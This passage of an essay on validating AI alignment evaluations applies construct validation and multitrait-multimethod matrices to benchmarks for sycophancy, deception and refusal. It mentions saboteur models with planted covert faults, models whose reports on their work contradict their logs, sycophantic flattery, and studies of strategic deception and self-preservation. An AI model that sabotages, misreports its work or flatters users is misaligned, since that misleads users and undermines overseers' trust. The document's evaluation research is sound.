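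Before blaming the evaluation for a miss, researchers have to confirm that they successfully planted the fault. For covert faults, this can require the kind of judgment they were trying to avoid. Treutlein and colleagues made their saboteurs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked them with a version of the same model. When used to look for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, this checker also reported some in the benign models.

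## Validating a measure by its pattern of correlations

Expert ratings, later incidents and planted faults are all imperfect criteria for an alignment evaluation. Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. In the 1950s, they developed a way to validate a test without relying on any single criterion. They predict what the scores should and shouldn't correlate with if the test measures the intended trait, then check whether the whole pattern of correlations matches.

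### A network of predictions

Psychologists call this method construct validation, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained its logic in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. It is meant for cases where no available criterion is fully adequate, and it avoids the "infinite frustration" of checking each criterion against a more ultimate one.

In one of their examples, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and other correlations can help decide between them. The test also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which should correlate with a measure of ambition, so only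 anxiety explains the whole pattern.

Cronbach and Meehl call the set of claims behind such predictions a nomological network. The claims link the construct to things people can observe and to other constructs. No measure in the network has the special status of a criterion. For instance, a psychiatrist might rate a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter, which may be no better a sign of rigidity than a test score. If four tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, they have something in common, but the correlations don't show that the psychiatrist's ratings are correct.

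A measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to validate it. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. They later trusted thermometers over touch because different observers got the same reading and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same temperature. An LLM judge could likewise become more trustworthy than expert ratings, but only if it predicted other evidence better than those ratings do.

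A network for sycophancy might predict that scores rise when developers train a model on users' approval, and that high-scoring models more often drop a correct answer when a user objects. It might also predict that scores hardly depend on the length of the answers. A judge that simply penalized long answers could agree with experts who disliked them too, but its scores would depend on length, contrary to the last prediction.

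Correlations can also give a rough range for how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the researchers define as irrelevant to creativity. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant, and at most 84% reflects creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, the minimum share that reflects creativity is 0.60², or 36%. This minimum is tentative because the test and the task might share something other than creativity.

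### Separating the behaviour from the method

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned this reasoning into a table of correlations. Researchers measure at least two traits, each with at least two methods. Measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should be distinct (discriminant validity).

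The table below uses invented numbers for a study that scores many models for sycophancy and deception, each by two methods. An LLM judge rates both behaviours from transcripts. Separately, a program measures sycophancy by counting how often each model drops a correct answer when a user objects, and deception by counting how often the model's report on its work contradicts the log.

| | Judge, sycophancy | Judge, deception | Count, sycophancy | Count, deception |
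|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, sycophancy | (0.80) | | | |
| Judge, deception | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Count, sycophancy | **0.50** | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| Count, deception | 0.40 | **0.50** | 0.70 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and those in bold compare two methods on the same behaviour. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Different methods should agree on the same trait well enough to be worth pursuing. Here they correlate at 0.50.
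2. This agreement should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods. It is, but only by 0.50 to 0.40.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. It isn't, because that correlation is 0.70.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same way whichever methods are used. Checking this takes at least three traits.

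The judge's sycophancy score therefore predicts its deception score better than it predicts the count of sycophantic behaviour. In a simple model of these numbers, 40% of the variance in each score is common to all four measures, 30% is specific to the method (0.70 − 0.40), 10% is specific to the behaviour (0.50 − 0.40), and 20% is noise. The method contributes three times as much variance as the behaviour, which a study that reported only the correlation of 0.50 would not have shown.

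The 40% could mean that models that flatter really do deceive more often, or that both methods measure something else, such as general capability. Campbell and Fiske describe the same ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the form of the questions for 21.5% and their subject for 11.5%. The general factor could have been practical skill or familiarity with multiple-choice tests.

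Many of the real matrices they collected looked worse than the invented one. In a study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but each correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait.

#### When the judge and the expert are one method

Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Most comparisons fall in between. When an LLM judge and an expert read the same transcript, their agreement is close to the reliability end.

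Suppose an expert joins the invented study and responds to the same features of the transcripts as the judge, such as an evasive tone. If the expert's scores contain all of the judge's method variance, their sycophancy scores correlate at 0.80, compared with 0.50 for the judge and the count. But the judge's sycophancy scores also correlate at 0.70 with the expert's deception scores. The gap between these two correlations with the expert is still only 0.10, so the higher agreement comes from the shared method. This shared method variance is the shared error S from the earlier model, and including a second behaviour makes it detectable.

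The check works only for errors that affect both behaviours. If the judge and the expert both overlook abandoned criticism when rating sycophancy, their agreement on sycophancy rises but the other correlations don't, so the shared error looks like genuine convergence. Detecting it requires a method that doesn't depend on reading the transcript in the same way.

A study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists shows how much the choice of methods can affect the correlation between ratings of the same trait. For assertiveness, ratings by the trainees' teammates correlated at 0.71 with ratings by the assessment staff, but at 0.46 with the trainees' ratings of themselves. The staff had seen the other ratings before making their own, so Campbell and Fiske gave more weight to the comparison between teammates and trainees. They attributed the staff's closer agreement with teammates partly to the staff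 having seen those ratings, and partly to both groups rating someone other than themselves and averaging several people's views.

### What AI benchmarks have in common

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the method to existing AI benchmarks, which nobody had designed to form such a matrix. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks, and grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

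Benchmarks of the same capability ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. A concept such as bias may cover several unrelated behaviours, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. But a company can't assume that a model that does well on one bias benchmark will do well on another.

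How a benchmark was scored also mattered. Desai and colleagues tested whether two benchmarks correlate more strongly when they share a concept or a scoring format. When they treated multiple choice, exact matching and LLM judges as separate formats, the effect of a shared format was about twice that of a shared concept (0.28 against 0.14). When they grouped the formats into LLM judges and everything else, the format effect was 0.53 and the concept effect disappeared. This resembles the invented matrix, in which the method has more influence than the behaviour. But the benchmarks did not cover every combination of concept and format, so it is hard to separate the judges' influence from that of the tasks they scored.

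#### Safety scores and general capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. A developer could then appear to make progress on safety just by training a more capable model.

The newer results are more mixed. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind. But models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise refusing harmless ones, and a single scale of general ability can't explain that trade-off.

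Individual benchmarks can also measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, given only that they often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. This score is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models.

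Capability can also lower a safety score. In one part of DecodingTrust, another benchmark, models use details such as race, gender and education to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the scoring penalises differences between groups. Greater knowledge of real inequality may therefore lower a model's score, which would explain the benchmark's negative correlation with knowledge tests.

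Desai and colleagues did not remove the influence of general ability before comparing benchmarks. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that standard statistical methods for extracting underlying abilities from capability benchmarks often produce a stand-in for model size. Two tests of different things can therefore correlate because large models do better on both.

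#### Several behaviours in one HarmBench score

The same reasoning applies to the items within a single benchmark. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard with four datasets that appear to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, average pass rates were 92–94%, which left little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67% across 81 models and 398 items.

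If a single tendency to refuse explained the results, one score per model should predict which items the model passes, after accounting for differences between items. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest. The table shows the prediction error as log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes most.

| Scores per AI model | Prediction error (lower is better) |
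|---|---|
| One | 0.322 |
| Three: direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, copyrighted text | 0.258 |
| Seven: one per subject, such as cybercrime | 0.255 |

Three scores predicted the responses clearly better than one, and using seven added little more. Copyright stood out most, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on whether the model has memorised it. Even without the copyright items, two scores predicted the responses better than one (0.278 against 0.293, where lower is better). Two models with the same HarmBench total can therefore differ on the behaviour someone cares about.

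A single total score can also create misleading differences between companies' models. When Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal, the two groups still had different pass rates on 13 items. Matching them separately on each of the three types of request reduced this to one item. Most of the differences may have come from combining unlike behaviours, but matching on separate scores may also have hidden real differences between the companies.

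All the scores came from two LLM judges. If the judges misread requests set in longer scenarios, their mistakes could look like a separate behaviour. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method, which would have been a useful comparison.

### Psychiatry's validators

Psychiatrists have used converging evidence for decades because they have no laboratory tests for most diagnoses. Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five kinds in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970): clinical description, laboratory studies, separation from other disorders, follow-up of patients and studies of their families. Psychiatrists later called these validators.

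Robins and Guze used follow-up and family studies to argue that "schizophrenia" with a good prognosis is a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia. Solomon (2022) reports in *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories* that close relatives of patients with a poor prognosis had schizophrenia more often, while relatives of those with a good prognosis more often had mood disorders. The groups overlapped, and some patients did better or worse than expected from their diagnosis. Robins and Guze expected better diagnostic criteria to reduce this overlap.

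*Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* objects that they had assumed from the start that the two illnesses were separate. If symptoms vary continuously, with no natural boundary between the groups, refining the criteria will not remove the overlap. A disorder can run in families whether or not such a boundary exists.

Validators can also conflict. The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler, who had expanded the list of validators in 1980, raised this problem in 1990. For schizotypal personality disorder, family studies supported a narrower definition than clinical symptoms did. He proposed resolving such conflicts by openly discussing values, since they could not be settled by evidence. Solomon writes that fifty years of research have improved the diagnoses but haven't led to a single classification, partly because psychiatrists have no standard way to combine conflicting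 evidence.

Alignment researchers could face the same choice. Suppose the same training causes models to flatter users and to abandon sound criticism, but a fix for one has no effect on the other. The shared cause suggests a single behaviour, sycophancy, but the fix's limited effect suggests two. The better definition may depend on its use. A developer who wants to repair a model needs a score for each behaviour, while one total may be enough to warn users. *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* similarly argues that a diagnosis can usefully predict outcomes and response to treatment even if it doesn't correspond to a distinct disease.

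### Why the pattern can be hard to interpret

If a theory is vague, the network of predictions drawn from it is a weak test of a measure. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a personality scale for "psychopathic deviates" on which professional actors scored high, as did hunters who had carelessly shot someone. They counted this as support because clinicians familiar with the scale would have predicted it, but they admitted that the theory was sketchy. A theory that fits both groups could probably be made to fit many others, unless researchers write down their predictions in advance.

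Theories about AI behaviour are often even looser. A researcher could argue that sycophantic models should deceive more, because flattery is a form of deception, or less, because they tend to act in ways that please whoever is checking their work. Either a positive or a negative correlation would then seem to confirm a theory. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. The paper presents its counts as indicative, but many benchmarks evidently give researchers little from which to derive predictions.

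Yu and colleagues also describe benchmark scores as proxies of proxies, because researchers first turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then turn the responses into a number. 68% of the benchmarks used isolated, single-turn prompts. If such a score fails to predict behaviour in long conversations, the prompts, the scoring or the theory could be at fault.

Cronbach and Meehl give three explanations for a failed prediction. The test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test of the prediction. Suppose training a model on users' approval doesn't raise the sycophancy scores a judge gives it. The judge may have missed an increase in sycophancy, the training may not cause sycophancy, or the researchers may have trained the model too briefly. Campbell and Fiske add that when two methods disagree about a trait, there may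 be no single trait to measure.

Researchers can narrow down the explanations by testing a prediction they already have good reason to believe. If they instruct a model to flatter users and confirm that it does, but its sycophancy score stays the same, the measure is probably flawed. Researchers could also use planted faults to test discriminant validity, by scoring each of Bloom's ten altered models for all ten quirks, not only its own. If the model instructed to become peppier also scored higher for unrelated quirks, the judge would probably be reacting to something more general.

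Few psychologists have carried out such programmes in full. As a result, Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Some AI researchers instead judge construct validity by reading studies. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), three authors independently rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and settled disagreements by majority vote. This method can reveal obvious gaps between a test and its purpose, but it again relies on expert ratings. Even a well-tested network shows only what a score measures, and Gottfredson treats whether that matters as a separate question.

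The small number of available models limits all these analyses. In the invented matrix, the conclusion depends on the difference between correlations of 0.50 and 0.70. With 31 independent models, one for each family in the study by Desai and colleagues, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 0.18 to 0.73 and 0.46 to 0.84. These are too wide to establish which correlation is really higher. Adding questions to each test makes the scores more reliable but doesn't add models. Adding models from the same company helps less than their number suggests, because they often share training data and methods. If a company tests only its own recent models, they may behave so similarly that even a good measure shows weak correlations.
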